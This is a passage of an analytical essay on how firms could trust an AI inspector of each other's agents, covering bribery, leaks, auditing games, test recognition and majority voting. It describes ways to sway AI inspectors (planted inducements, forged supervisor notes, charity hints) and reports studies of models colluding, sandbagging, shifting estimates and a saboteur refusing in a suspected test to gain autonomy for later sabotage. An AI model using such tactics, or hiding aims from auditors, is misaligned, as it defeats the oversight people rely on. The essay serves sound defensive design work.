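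Future fees also work against A if B pays them. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) models an auditor as less independent the more she loses by rejecting a client's report. Neither side can enforce a corrupt bargain in court, so a long relationship helps hold it together. Tirole suggests that this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around.

Apart from deterrence, a bond has the advantage that the firms can use it to compensate A, whereas A doesn't get its 20 back when an inspector loses its reputation.

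### False fails, threats and stolen secrets

Neither A nor B would normally buy a false fail, because both would lose the deal. Firm C, the third pump maker, might buy one if it would lose customers once A and B pool their reports. If the deal would cost C 8, C would pay up to 8 to block it, which is more than B would pay for a false pass. But a false fail is riskier for the inspector to sell than a false pass, because B knows its policy was honest and will contest the verdict.

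The certificate protects B here too. Only B needs to see it, so A still learns just one bit. But the firms have to agree beforehand on which test inputs are fair, because a strange enough message might make almost any agent misbehave, and C could pay the inspector to find one.

An inspector could also demand money from an honest B by threatening to fail it. If A is honest and has passed, a fail costs B 10, so B might pay almost that much. The option to appeal to another inspector weakens the threat. If an appeal costs 1 and clears an honest policy 95% of the time, refusing to pay costs B about 1.5 on average, the fee plus a 5% chance of losing 10. If the first inspector must refund the fee whenever it loses the appeal, refusing costs B only 0.55. A reward for fails would make extortion worse if the inspector needed no proof, because it would earn 15 by failing B and have no reason to settle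 for 10.

The most valuable thing an inspector could sell may be the agents' policies. C might pay far more than 15 for a copy of B's agent, so a bond large enough to prevent false passes might not prevent that sale. Limiting the inspector to a one-bit report helps only if no other information can get out. An inspector that keeps B's files on its own computers can still email them to C.

In a sealed setup like the auditor in a box, where a short program releases only the verdict, the inspector could leak the files only through its verdicts. Each pass or fail carries one bit, so leaking one megabyte of code and instructions (8 million bits) would take 8 million inspections. It would also make the verdicts unreliable, because they would encode the files instead of reporting what the inspector found, and test policies would reveal the errors.

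Some secrets, however, are short enough to leak through verdicts alone. A typical 256-bit access key would fit into 256 of them. Even without corrupting the inspector, A could learn a lot by choosing its questions carefully. If A asks the inspector to check the promise "B's agent never quotes below 400", the verdict reveals something about B's prices, and twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one price from a million. B should be able to approve or reject each question and limit how many A can ask. The inspector should also release each verdict at a fixed time, because a delay can carry information too.

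### Buying the people and the training behind an AI inspector

If the inspector is an AI model, the simplest bribe goes to its operator, who can change the model's instructions, swap in a weaker version or alter the verdict. The inspector's bond may not deter the operator's staff, because an engineer who takes the money didn't post it. If the engineer would lose only a job worth 50 and has a 10% chance of being caught, the engineer's price is 5, less than the 5.5 that B will pay. Requiring two engineers to approve every change would raise the price to 10.

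B might instead pay to influence how the operator trains or updates the model, for example by slipping in examples where policies like its own pass. One payment could then secure a pass in every later inspection. The frauds would probably be discovered together or not at all, so the larger bond is needed. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that if several agents of similar ability build the verifier together, they can be fairly confident that none of them has secretly biased it. The pump firms would also need to supervise every later update together.

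Feedback can make an AI inspector lenient even if nobody is trying to buy it. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which two AI agents repeatedly check each other's work. The rules let an agent accept the other's work only after reading its complete log, but the log is too long to send, so the agent should always reject. But the feedback depends on whether the work was correct. If it is correct with probability *p*, accepting unseen earns 10*p* on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − *p*). The work was correct in 87% of cases, so agents that followed the rule were repeatedly told they were wrong, and they gradually came to accept everything.

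An extra penalty λ for accepting bad work fixes this only if it is large enough. Luo and colleagues show that, with 1 point for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, accepting unseen still pays more unless λ is at least

(4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*),

which is about 11 when *p* is 87%. The pump deal could be worse. If half of policies cheat but only one breach in ten comes to light, 95% of policies will look honest in hindsight, and the penalty would have to be 36. Luo and colleagues instead trained a model with rewards that depended on whether it had seen the evidence. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted unseen work fell from 65% to 1%, and the model did its own tasks about as well as before.

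Agents can keep accepting unseen work after the rewards for it stop. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used a version of the same game in which pairs of agents learned to accept unseen work, then told them the rewards had stopped. They still accepted it in 56% to 100% of episodes, depending on the model. A fine of 10 points had no significant effect. A fine with a message naming the violation cut the rate to 19% for OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% for a DeepSeek model and 86% for a Gemini model. Wiping the agents' memories ended the behaviour in every case. An AI inspector should therefore start each inspection with an empty memory, which also prevents the long relationships that Tirole worried about.

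When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, they rejected nearly all the faulty work he had planted. Much of the problem came from a rule they couldn't satisfy, so the firms should make sure the inspector can get the evidence it is supposed to read.

### Making an offer to the model itself

B could also address the model directly by putting an offer in the files it submits. In the closest experiment, *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested twelve language model settings in the role of an auditor estimating a figure in a company's accounts. Someone then disputed the estimate without offering new evidence, sometimes hinting at a career benefit. The models changed their estimates less when given the hint, which they identified as a threat to their independence. Most also resisted the client's finance chief, but they gave way to their own superiors, colleagues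 and a reviewer from another firm. B might therefore do better to forge a message from the inspector's supervisor than to offer a reward.

Open offers may fail partly because they look like bribes. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered models secret tools that would give them an advantage over their rivals in a game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused when the offer called the advantage unfair. When the wording was neutral, Claude accepted one of two tools every time and the other 49% of the time, and Qwen accepted them 58% and 90% of the time, respectively. An inspector that refuses a payment labelled a bribe might still accept one labelled a "partnership bonus".

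It is less clear whether money affects what a model does. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), telling models they would gain or lose money made them report more motivation beforehand but did not improve their performance. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that incentives stated only in a prompt appeared to have no effect, and distinguishes these from incentives built into the scoring of the task. This difference may explain why deposits worked for Liu and colleagues, whose agents could actually win or lose them. If so, an inspector with its own account or lasting memory would be easier to bribe than one with neither.

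B could also offer something the model already favours. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, with the user adding that a good cause would get a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates towards that side. In one example, the estimate had to be below 40 million, and Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly stating that it was being honest. Qwen and Gemini models more often admitted what they were doing.

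Many of these shifts were small, and a pass-or-fail verdict can shift less than a guess about giraffes. But in a borderline case, B could try to sway the inspector by mentioning in its files that profits from the deal will fund a children's hospital. The inspector should see only what bears on the promise, so the firms should remove everything about what happens after a pass.

None of these experiments offered an AI inspector anything for approving a private policy that breaks a promise. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) put AI agents in simulated governments where bribery was possible, but it cautions that its corruption rates reflect its rules and prompts. Nobody has measured how large an offer must be to change a verdict, or whether a model becomes harder to bribe as the chance of discovery rises. The *p* × *L* rule assumes that it does, so the rule is safer to apply to the inspector's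 operator than to the model.

The firms can fill part of the gap themselves by submitting each test policy that cheats twice, once unchanged and once with an inducement in its files, such as a promised donation, a forged note from the operator or a neutrally worded offer of payment. As with the name swap, a few dozen cheating policies would be enough to detect a large effect, but a small one would take hundreds.

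## Checking an inspector that is itself an AI

An AI inspector that nobody can bribe may still give false reports, because its training may have left it with aims that differ from its job. It might be lenient with agents built on its own model, or approve any policy that gives AI systems more freedom, while judging everything else fairly. Testing it on policies with known breaches will reveal such an aim only if the inspector acts on it during the tests.

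So A wants someone to verify the inspector's aims. The evidence may include billions of weights and thousands of transcripts, so the verifier will probably be an AI as well. A then has the same doubt about the verifier, then about whoever checks the verifier, and so on in a regress. At every step, A must ask whether a system it can't read will keep a promise when nobody is watching, which is the question it first had about B's agent.

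AI developers already face the problem that an AI used to check other AIs must itself be checked. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to generate training data for later ones, write research code, monitor other AI agents and help assess new models. A dishonest model could therefore help approve its own successor.

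### How much extra checkers help

Suppose each AI in the chain has a 10% chance of being bad, meaning it passes every cheating policy or vouches for any bad AI below it in real cases. A good checker catches a bad AI 80% of the time, and the firms replace each bad AI it catches with a good one.

With no checker, A has a 10% chance of relying on a bad inspector. With one checker, a bad inspector survives if the checker is also bad (10%), or if the checker is good but misses it (90% × 20% = 18%). The chance falls to 10% × 28% = 2.8%. A second checker examines only the first, so it helps only by making the first more reliable. If *x*ₙ is the chance of relying on a bad inspector with *n* checkers, then

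*x*ₙ₊₁ = 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8*x*ₙ),

which settles at 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. Even a checker that A could trust completely would miss one bad inspector in five, so the chance can't fall below 2%. Halving the miss rate of a single checker brings it to 1.9%, which is better than an endless chain of the original checkers.

The chain also assumes that the checkers' faults are independent. If one developer trained all the checkers, or they were all trained on the same text, one fault could affect every level. The table adds a 3% chance of such a shared fault and shows the false-pass rate A faces if a good inspector passes 5% of cheating policies.

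| Checkers | Chance of a bad inspector, independent faults | A's false-pass rate | Chance with a 3% shared fault | A's false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 14.5% | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| One | 2.8% | 7.7% | 5.7% | 10.4% |
| Two | 2.2% | 7.1% | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| Endless | 2.2% | 7.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% |

After accounting for its doubts about wording, binding, completeness and evidence, A can accept a false-pass rate of about 9%, and therefore roughly a 4% chance that the inspector is bad. One independent checker is enough to meet that limit. Adding checkers that have the shared fault will never meet it, so A would do better to spend its money on a checker from an unrelated source.

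### How well auditors find hidden aims

The 80% catch rate is an assumption. Researchers measure real catch rates with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it.

In the best-known game, run in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit the biases of its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the model and three found the hidden objective. That is encouraging, but with only four attempts on one model, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

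People can't play the same auditing game twice, so Anthropic then built AI auditors that could. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, tending to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The agents needed tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data, so the firms should ask for an inspector whose weights and training data an auditor can examine. Anthropic cautions that it developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so the figures may not be representative.

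Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test. They made 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained every version not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied passages of raw text, which the tested version then continued without the usual chat format.

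How the researchers trained the target mattered as much as the tool. The investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time, averaged over the tools, on the easiest group of targets, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real inspector with a hidden aim would resemble.

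One of the 14 behaviours is close to what the pump firms fear. The model gave researchers from one company only praise and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this bias, and tools that read the model's internal activity didn't help. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote users who said they worked for that company. With this clue, the investigator found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The pump firms could similarly have the inspector write the files it expects to receive and check whose names appear.

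These figures may be too optimistic for A. The investigator knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, but an auditor of a real inspector would have to allow that it might have none. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than aims that develop more diffusely.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of a model with known behaviours, then trained a single small add-on to the weights that made each version describe its own behaviour. An investigator with this add-on succeeded in 59% of attempts on the models from *AuditBench*, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tried. On a copy of the model from the 2025 game, the add-on elicited 16 of 52 planted habits, up from 2 without it, but never the aim that connected them.

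The add-on also gave a weak signal in a game where ten other methods had failed. The models in the game were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. With the add-on, 33.0% of their responses described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't sandbag. But the add-on worked less well on behaviours that were already in the base model when the researchers trained the add-on. For two such behaviours, the rate of correct self-reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. This is a concern for the pump firms because an inspector's aims may date from its original training.

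Human review still improves an AI inspector's results. Treutlein and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to judge the five models. He identified all five correctly and was more than 97% sure about each saboteur. The auditor's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the evidence. The pump firms should therefore read the inspector's most suspicious verdicts themselves, even if its average score looks good. Catching all three saboteurs is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and these saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did.

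The next table applies the model to some of these rates, assuming one checker and no shared fault. A needs a checker that catches at least 64% of bad inspectors.

| Auditor and target | Attempts that found the hidden behaviour | Chance that A relies on a bad inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams, 2025 game | 75% | 3.3% |
| Investigator with introspection add-on, Shenoy and colleagues | 59% | 4.7% |
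| Investigator with its best tool, Sheshadri and colleagues | 58% | 4.8% |
| Pooled AI agents, 2025 game | 42% | 6.2% |
| Investigator on the hardest targets, Sheshadri and colleagues | 22% | 8.0% |

Only the human teams meet the threshold, and their result comes from four attempts. The AI investigators used models that are modest by current standards. Stronger investigators may do better, but a stronger inspector may also be better at hiding.

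### Inspectors that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. In one transcript that Treutlein and colleagues published, a supposed manager pressed a saboteur model to release another AI model without permission. The saboteur correctly refused. But in its written reasoning, it had described its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and noted that the situation might be a test, in which case refusing might earn it more autonomy for real sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour.

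Suppose a bad inspector passes every cheating policy that it takes for a real case, and otherwise has the same 5% false-pass rate as a good inspector. If it mistakes one test in ten for a real case, its false-pass rate on tests is 14.5%, and the firms need about 60 cheating test policies for an 80% chance of noticing the difference from 5%. If it mistakes only one test in a hundred, its false-pass rate is just under 6%, and they need about 4,300 policies. Making the tests more realistic can therefore greatly reduce the number needed.

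Automated audits have not been very realistic so far. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how hard it is to distinguish audits of coding agents from real use. When they gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments, the audits' average "realism win rate" rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. If the measure compares an audit with a real transcript, as its name suggests, 50% would mean that a judge couldn't tell them apart. The extra realism did not significantly change how often the audited models cheated on their tasks, which is mildly reassuring.

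The pump firms have an easier job, because their inspector sees only a set of files. They can build tests from the real policies of past deals by inserting a breach into each. They can also make real cases look like tests by removing names and dates and using the same format for both. If the inspector can't tell tests from real cases, it has to treat every case as a possible test.

B can undo this by putting a signal in its files that only a bad inspector would recognise, so the firms may also want to see what influenced a verdict. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) studies models that translate another model's internal activity into sentences. One of its tests checks whether these explanations reveal that a hint has misled the model. This is close to checking whether a note in B's files swayed the inspector. The paper's improvements raised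 test scores and reduced false claims, but training the translators for longer made some of the auditing results worse. The translator is also a trained model, so A would have to decide how far to trust it too.

### Evidence that a simple program can check

A certificate can end the regress because the program that checks it has no aims. If the inspector must attach a certificate to its report, A can rely on the report even if the inspector is untrustworthy, as long as the checking program is correct.

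A fail is easy to certify, but a false pass is the bigger danger from a bad inspector, and a pass is harder to certify because the promise says that something never happens. It becomes possible if the firms restate the promise in terms of permissions. The inspector first lists every pair (*x*, *y*) such that data can move from account or process *x* to account or process *y*. It then supplies a set *S* with three properties:

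- *S* contains the folder where B keeps A's reports.
- *S* contains no sales account.
- If *S* contains *x* and data can move from *x* to *y*, then *S* also contains *y*.

If all three properties hold, no chain of permitted steps leads from the reports to sales. A short program can check the properties by looking at each pair once, however the inspector produced *S*. Suppose B's nightly backup copies the folder into a data warehouse that feeds a sales dashboard. The third property fails if the inspector leaves the warehouse out of *S*, and the second fails if it includes both the warehouse and the dashboard. Proof-carrying contracts divide the work the same way for single actions.

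This certificate covers what B's systems could do, which is a stricter test than what they will do. If B's agent can email anyone in the company, no such set exists, even if the agent would never write to sales. B must then either remove the permission or ask the inspector to judge the agent's behaviour. A still depends on the list of pairs being complete, so someone other than B should extract it from B's servers.

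A small experiment by Shumailov and colleagues supports having an AI write a checking program instead of judging directly. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, to judge whether colourings of a thousand random graphs were valid, meaning that no two linked points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time, but it more often wrote correct code for checking a colouring. Newer models would surely judge better, but people can still read a short program more easily than they can verify a model's aims.

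Even partial certificates help A more than extra checkers do. Suppose the certificates block nine in ten of the cheating policies that a bad inspector would otherwise pass. If there is a 10% chance that the inspector is bad and A uses no checker, A's false-pass rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%, which is under its 9% limit.

### Limiting what a bad inspector can do

Where no certificate exists, the firms can restrict the inspector so that bad aims do less harm. Shumailov and colleagues' version, the Trusted Capable Model Environment, has three conditions. The model must be stateless, keeping nothing from one use to the next. The parties must fix in advance what information goes in and out, and be able to verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. The model must also be trustworthy and capable of the task.

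For example, the inspector could be an open model built into a chip. The parties could compare an X-ray of the chip with its blueprints, put the chip in a cage that blocks radio signals, cut its power between uses, and let the model answer only with a number from one to ten.

The first two conditions remove most of the ways a bad inspector could act on its aims. It can't remember which firm it favoured last time, contact B, or send out A's files. It can still give the wrong verdict if something in the current files prompts it to, and A loses 20 from a false pass. The third condition rules this out only by assuming that someone has already vetted the model, and trusting whoever did so brings back the regress.

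Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working system along these lines, running open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters inside a TEE. They required the system to do its task correctly, keep inputs confidential, stay useful for other tasks, provide evidence of what it computed, run efficiently and serve several parties. None of these six requirements concerns the model's aims, and the system can do its task only as well as the model inside it can.

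Most of Duddu and He's work concerns leaks. In one test, one party gave a model a private document and others asked questions about it. Hostile questions made the unprotected models reveal protected details in 59% to 100% of cases. They retrained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to screen every answer and rewrite those that leaked. The leak rate fell to between 1% and 3%. The answers stayed almost as close to the correct ones as before, but accuracy on general-knowledge and common-sense questions fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Generating an answer took 2 to 3 seconds, screening it took another 8.6 seconds, and rewriting a flagged answer took 29.4 seconds more.

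The pump firms' inspector releases only one bit for each policy, so it has little need for such screening unless the firms also want a written explanation. The signed evidence is more useful to them. It ties each answer to a particular model, set of instructions and input, and added only about 0.1% to the running time. A can use it to check that the inspector judging B today is the one the auditors examined.

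The leak figures also show how a careful design can still contain a shared fault. Duddu and He chose a screening model, Qwen3-8B, from a different maker than the models it screened, but they also used it to judge whether the final answers contained indirect leaks. If it fails to recognise some kind of hint, it will miss that hint in both screening and judging, and the measured rate will be too low. Their count of word-for-word leaks, which fell to about 1%, doesn't depend on that model. They also warn that their figures are a lower bound because they counted only the details that a software tool had marked as sensitive.

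### Building the inspector together

The firms could also build the inspector together, as *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests, so that neither could secretly bias it. A and B could start with a public model that neither made and adapt it with training examples that both approved. To generate the random numbers used in training, each firm could choose a secret number and send the other a hash of it. Once both had received the hashes, they could reveal their numbers and combine them. The result would be random if at least one firm chose its number at random, which would block the undetectable backdoors that depend on tampering with the random numbers used in training.

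Building the arbitrator jointly protects each firm against the other, but not against a bias that neither introduced, such as one that came with the public model or one that both missed in the training examples. The essay also assumes that the arbitrator would be far more capable than the agents it judges, and admits that even this might not be enough. Its example is a worm with 302 nerve cells that researchers still largely do not understand. A commenter replied that researchers may know only how the worm's nerve cells are wired and not how strong the connections are, whereas an inspector would have all of an agent's weights. If the commenter is right, the worm is little evidence of how hard an agent would be to read.

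The cost objection is easier to quantify for the pump firms. If the firms consider only one deal and half of firms cheat, a 10% chance of a bad inspector raises the false-pass rate from 5% to 14.5% and costs an honest A about 0.9 on average. Two honest firms together would pay at most about 1.8 per deal for an inspector that was certain to be good. That is unlikely to cover the cost of building one unless they spread it over a great many deals. The essay suggests that demand might be temporary, because the parties would need an arbitrator mainly until they had made their most valuable commitments. That would limit the total cost of running the arbitrator but leave fewer deals over which to spread the cost of building it.

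### Comparing the inspector with an independent build

Computer security has an older version of the regress. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described adding two hidden pieces of code to a compiler, a program that turns human-readable source code into machine code. The first inserted a secret password whenever the compiler compiled the login program. The second inserted both pieces whenever the compiler compiled its own source code. After compiling the altered compiler once, he could delete both pieces from its source. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the altered one would still contain both pieces.

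AI development has a similar loop wherever one model helps train the next. Treutlein and colleagues made their saboteurs by instructing a model to sabotage, removing the instructions and private reasoning from its transcripts, and training on what remained. When they later gave one saboteur the opening "The next time I'm deployed," it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. They think this may be subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through training data that doesn't mention it. But some of the transcripts used for training contained obvious sabotage, so the model may have learned from those instead.

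David A. Wheeler (2009) gave a remedy for compilers in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Suppose A has a compiler's source code and a machine-code file that someone claims to have made from it. A first compiles the source with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although its file looks different. A then uses that result to compile the source again. If the suspect file is a faithful translation of the source, the second result should match it bit for bit. If the file contains a trap, the two will differ, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trap. Wheeler applied the method to real compilers, including the GNU C compiler, and used it to expose the trap in a small Lisp compiler published by Wolfgang Goerigk.

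For an AI inspector, the equivalent check would be to repeat its training on independent equipment and compare the weights. Large training runs rarely give identical weights twice, because small differences in the order of calculations add up, and a second run costs about as much as the first. An exact match would also show only that the weights came from the stated data and code. Thompson's trap was not in the source, so a clean copy of the source was enough to expose it. But an AI's bad goal may come from the training data, in which case an exact repeat of the training would reproduce it.

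If the firms trained a second inspector separately and compared verdicts, they would struggle to detect a rare trap. Two good inspectors that each make independent mistakes on 5% of policies will disagree on about 9.5% of them, so disagreements caused by a trap that affected one policy in a thousand would be hard to tell apart from ordinary errors. Wheeler's method is still worth using on the small program that checks certificates, since that program is ordinary software.

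### What a track record is worth

A long record of correct verdicts is the easiest evidence to collect. If the inspector has judged 300 cheating policies and never passed one, A can be 95% confident that the inspector's false-pass rate on such policies is below 1%. But if a bad inspector would have judged those cases just as well, A learns nothing about the inspector's aims from the record. If A thought there was a 10% chance that the inspector was bad, it should still think so after seeing the record.

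*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* makes this argument about agents whose stakes keep rising, the setting for last-mile betrayal. A commenter on the essay replied that if honesty at low stakes is weak evidence, fewer dishonest agents will bother with it, which makes it stronger evidence until the two effects balance. This seems plausible for agents that weigh what they give up by appearing honest. An inspector gives up almost nothing by reporting honestly on a small case, so the reply probably shouldn't reassure agent A much.

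The same commenter suggested steering towards many small interactions instead of a few large ones. The pump firms could do this by sharing a twelfth of the reports each month, with a new inspection each time. If another body rechecks one verdict in five, as before, a single false pass on the whole deal has a 19% chance of being caught. If the inspector has to give a false pass every month for a year, the chance that at least one is caught is 92%. A would also have lost less by the time it found out. The firms would pay for twelve inspections instead of one, and they would have to start a new record whenever the operator updated the model.

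## Dividing the inspection among several inspectors

Instead of having a second inspector recheck one verdict in five, the firms could send every policy to several inspectors and let them vote. A would then no longer have to believe that one particular inspector is competent and honest, only that most of the inspectors won't be wrong or bribed on the same policy.

### What a majority vote gains

Suppose five inspectors each pass 10% of cheating policies, and a policy passes if at least three of them pass it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a cheating policy gets through is

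10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

If 3% of cheating policies contain something that fools all five inspectors at once, such as a disguise that none of them has learned to detect, the panel's false-pass rate rises from about 0.9% to about 3.8%. This is called a common-mode failure.

| Inspectors voting | False-pass rate, independent mistakes | False-pass rate with a 3% common-mode failure |
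|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| Endless | 0% | 3% |

Three inspectors are enough to bring A under its limit of about 9%. Majority voting also reduces false fails. If each inspector fails 5% of honest policies, a majority of five fails only about 0.1% of them. Requiring all five to pass a policy would be a poor choice, because it would lower the false-pass rate only from 3.8% to 3% and would fail 23% of honest policies.

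If half of firms cheat, using five inspectors instead of one raises an honest A's average gain from about 3.3 to 4.6 per deal. An honest B's gain rises by the same amount, so the two firms together should pay no more than about 0.65 per deal for each of the four extra inspectors.

A vote also makes a pass harder to buy. If B has bribed one of the five inspectors, a cheating policy still needs passes from two of the other four, which happens about 8% of the time, including common-mode failures. If B has bribed two, the figure is 29%. B has to bribe three to guarantee a pass, which is worth only 5.5 to B, so each of the three would get less than 2 and would have two accomplices who could report the deal.

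More inspectors mean more copies of each policy, though. If each inspector independently has a 2% chance of leaking B's files, the chance that at least one of five does is 9.6%. The firms can't solve this by giving each inspector a fifth of the files, because some breaches show up only when somebody sees the parts together. The backup script looks harmless to an inspector who doesn't know that a sales dashboard reads the warehouse.

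### Mistakes that inspectors share

The 3% figure assumes that every other mistake is independent, which is probably too optimistic, because mistakes tend to cluster on the policies that are hardest to judge. Suppose one cheating policy in ten hides its breach well enough to fool each inspector 80% of the time, while the other nine fool each inspector about 2% of the time. Each inspector working alone still passes about 10% of cheating policies, and a majority of five passes 9.4%, so the four extra inspectors barely help. B will also try to write one of the policies that are hard to judge.

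AI inspectors are especially likely to make some of the same mistakes if, as Pombal and colleagues suspect, most models are related. When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Choosing five models from five companies helps, but A shouldn't treat them as five independent judges.

The firms can measure how much the inspectors' mistakes overlap on the models they plan to use. Suppose two inspectors each pass 10% of cheating policies. If their mistakes are independent, both will pass the same policy about 1% of the time, or about 3 times in 300 cheating test policies. If both pass the same 15, half of each inspector's mistakes are shared. Each inspector's error rate is 10% in either case, so A needs to see both inspectors' verdicts on each policy.

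Inspectors that use different methods should be less likely to miss the same things. One might read the code, another run the agent on invented reports, and a third list the accounts that data can reach. But under a majority vote, if only the third inspector can see the nightly backup, the other two will outvote it. A fail from any one of them should therefore block the deal. With a 5% false-fail rate each, the three together would wrongly fail about 14% of honest policies. To recover some of those deals, the firms would need an appeal process, with the risks already described.

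### How many inspectors must be honest

A vote is useful only if everyone counts the same votes. A dishonest inspector could tell A that B's policy passed and tell the other inspectors that it failed. Byzantine agreement is the problem of settling on one answer despite such dishonest participants. If the inspectors can only exchange private messages, reaching agreement with *f* faulty inspectors requires at least 3*f* + 1 inspectors in total.

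Three inspectors are too few to withstand one liar. Suppose inspector 2 tells inspector 1 "pass", but inspector 3 tells inspector 1 that inspector 2 said "fail". Inspector 1 can't tell whether inspector 2 gave them different answers or inspector 3 is lying. A fourth inspector provides the extra report needed to resolve the conflict. In general, there must be more than three times as many inspectors as liars, so five inspectors can withstand one liar, and withstanding two takes seven.

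Signed verdicts make the problem much easier, because inspector 3 can't forge inspector 2's signature. If all five inspectors sign their verdicts and publish them where both firms can see them, the majority verdict is correct even if two inspectors lie, provided the other three judge the policy correctly.

Game theorists have asked more broadly whether players can do without a trusted third party by talking among themselves. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) assume that up to *k* players will collude if any of them gains by it, and that up to *t* others may do anything, because nobody knows what they want. An arrangement is robust if the colluders can't gain, even with help from the unpredictable players, and if the unpredictable players can't make anyone else worse off.

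If there are more than 3*k* + 3*t* players, they can talk among themselves to bring about any robust outcome that a mediator can. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) shows which extra assumptions allow a smaller group. "Approximate" in the table means that a player might still gain a tiny amount by deviating.

| Players must number more than | What else they need | Fewest players if *k* = 1, *t* = 0 | Fewest players if *k* = 1, *t* = 1 |
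|---|---|---|---|
| 3*k* + 3*t* | Nothing further | 4 | 7 |
| 2*k* + 3*t* | Known payoffs and a way to punish | 3 | 6 |
| 2*k* + 2*t* | Public broadcasts; approximate | 3 | 5 |
| *k* + 3*t* | Cryptography; approximate | 2 | 5 |
| *k* + *t* | Cryptography and a registry of public keys; approximate | 2 | 3 |

A and B are only two participants, and each will act in its own interest, so *k* is at least 1. To use the general result, they therefore need to recruit two outsiders, or five if they also want protection against one participant that behaves unpredictably.

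Two players can use cryptography to manage without an inspector, but this has drawbacks. The length of their conversation has to depend on the payoffs, so each needs to know what the other stands to gain, and a firm that plans to break its promise won't disclose that. Two players also have no protection in any row if one of them behaves unpredictably.

The row that requires a punishment may suit the pump deal better. If anyone misbehaves, both firms can walk away, which leaves each with 0 instead of 10. One outsider would then be enough, as long as it also loses something when the firms walk away. The firms could arrange this by paying the outsider for completing the procedure, whatever the verdict. But they couldn't fix the number of rounds in advance, because in some three-player games the threat of punishment stops working when the players know the end is near.

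These bounds are limits on what is possible in general, and a particular deal may work with fewer players. The bigger limitation for the pump firms is that conversation can replace only what a mediator says. Breaking the promise in the pump deal is more profitable whatever anyone says, so the firms still need something that ties each agent to the policy that passed inspection. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that their results move the trust elsewhere. The players must trust that nobody can intercept their messages, and the smallest groups must trust whoever runs the registry of keys.

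### Judging a policy that no inspector sees

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute something from private data while learning only the result. In its simplest form, B splits each number in its files into random pieces and gives one piece to each inspector. It might split 7 into 23, −31 and 15, and 5 into −4, 19 and −10. The inspectors each add their two pieces and get 19, −12 and 5, which sum to 12, and none of them sees the original 7 or 5. Multiplication is harder because the inspectors have to exchange messages.

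This would fix the secrecy problem, since any single inspector who leaked would hold only random numbers. Without cryptographic assumptions, the method works if fewer than a third of the inspectors are dishonest. With cryptography, it can keep the data secret even if only one inspector is honest, but a dishonest inspector may then be able to stop the computation or learn the result before the others.

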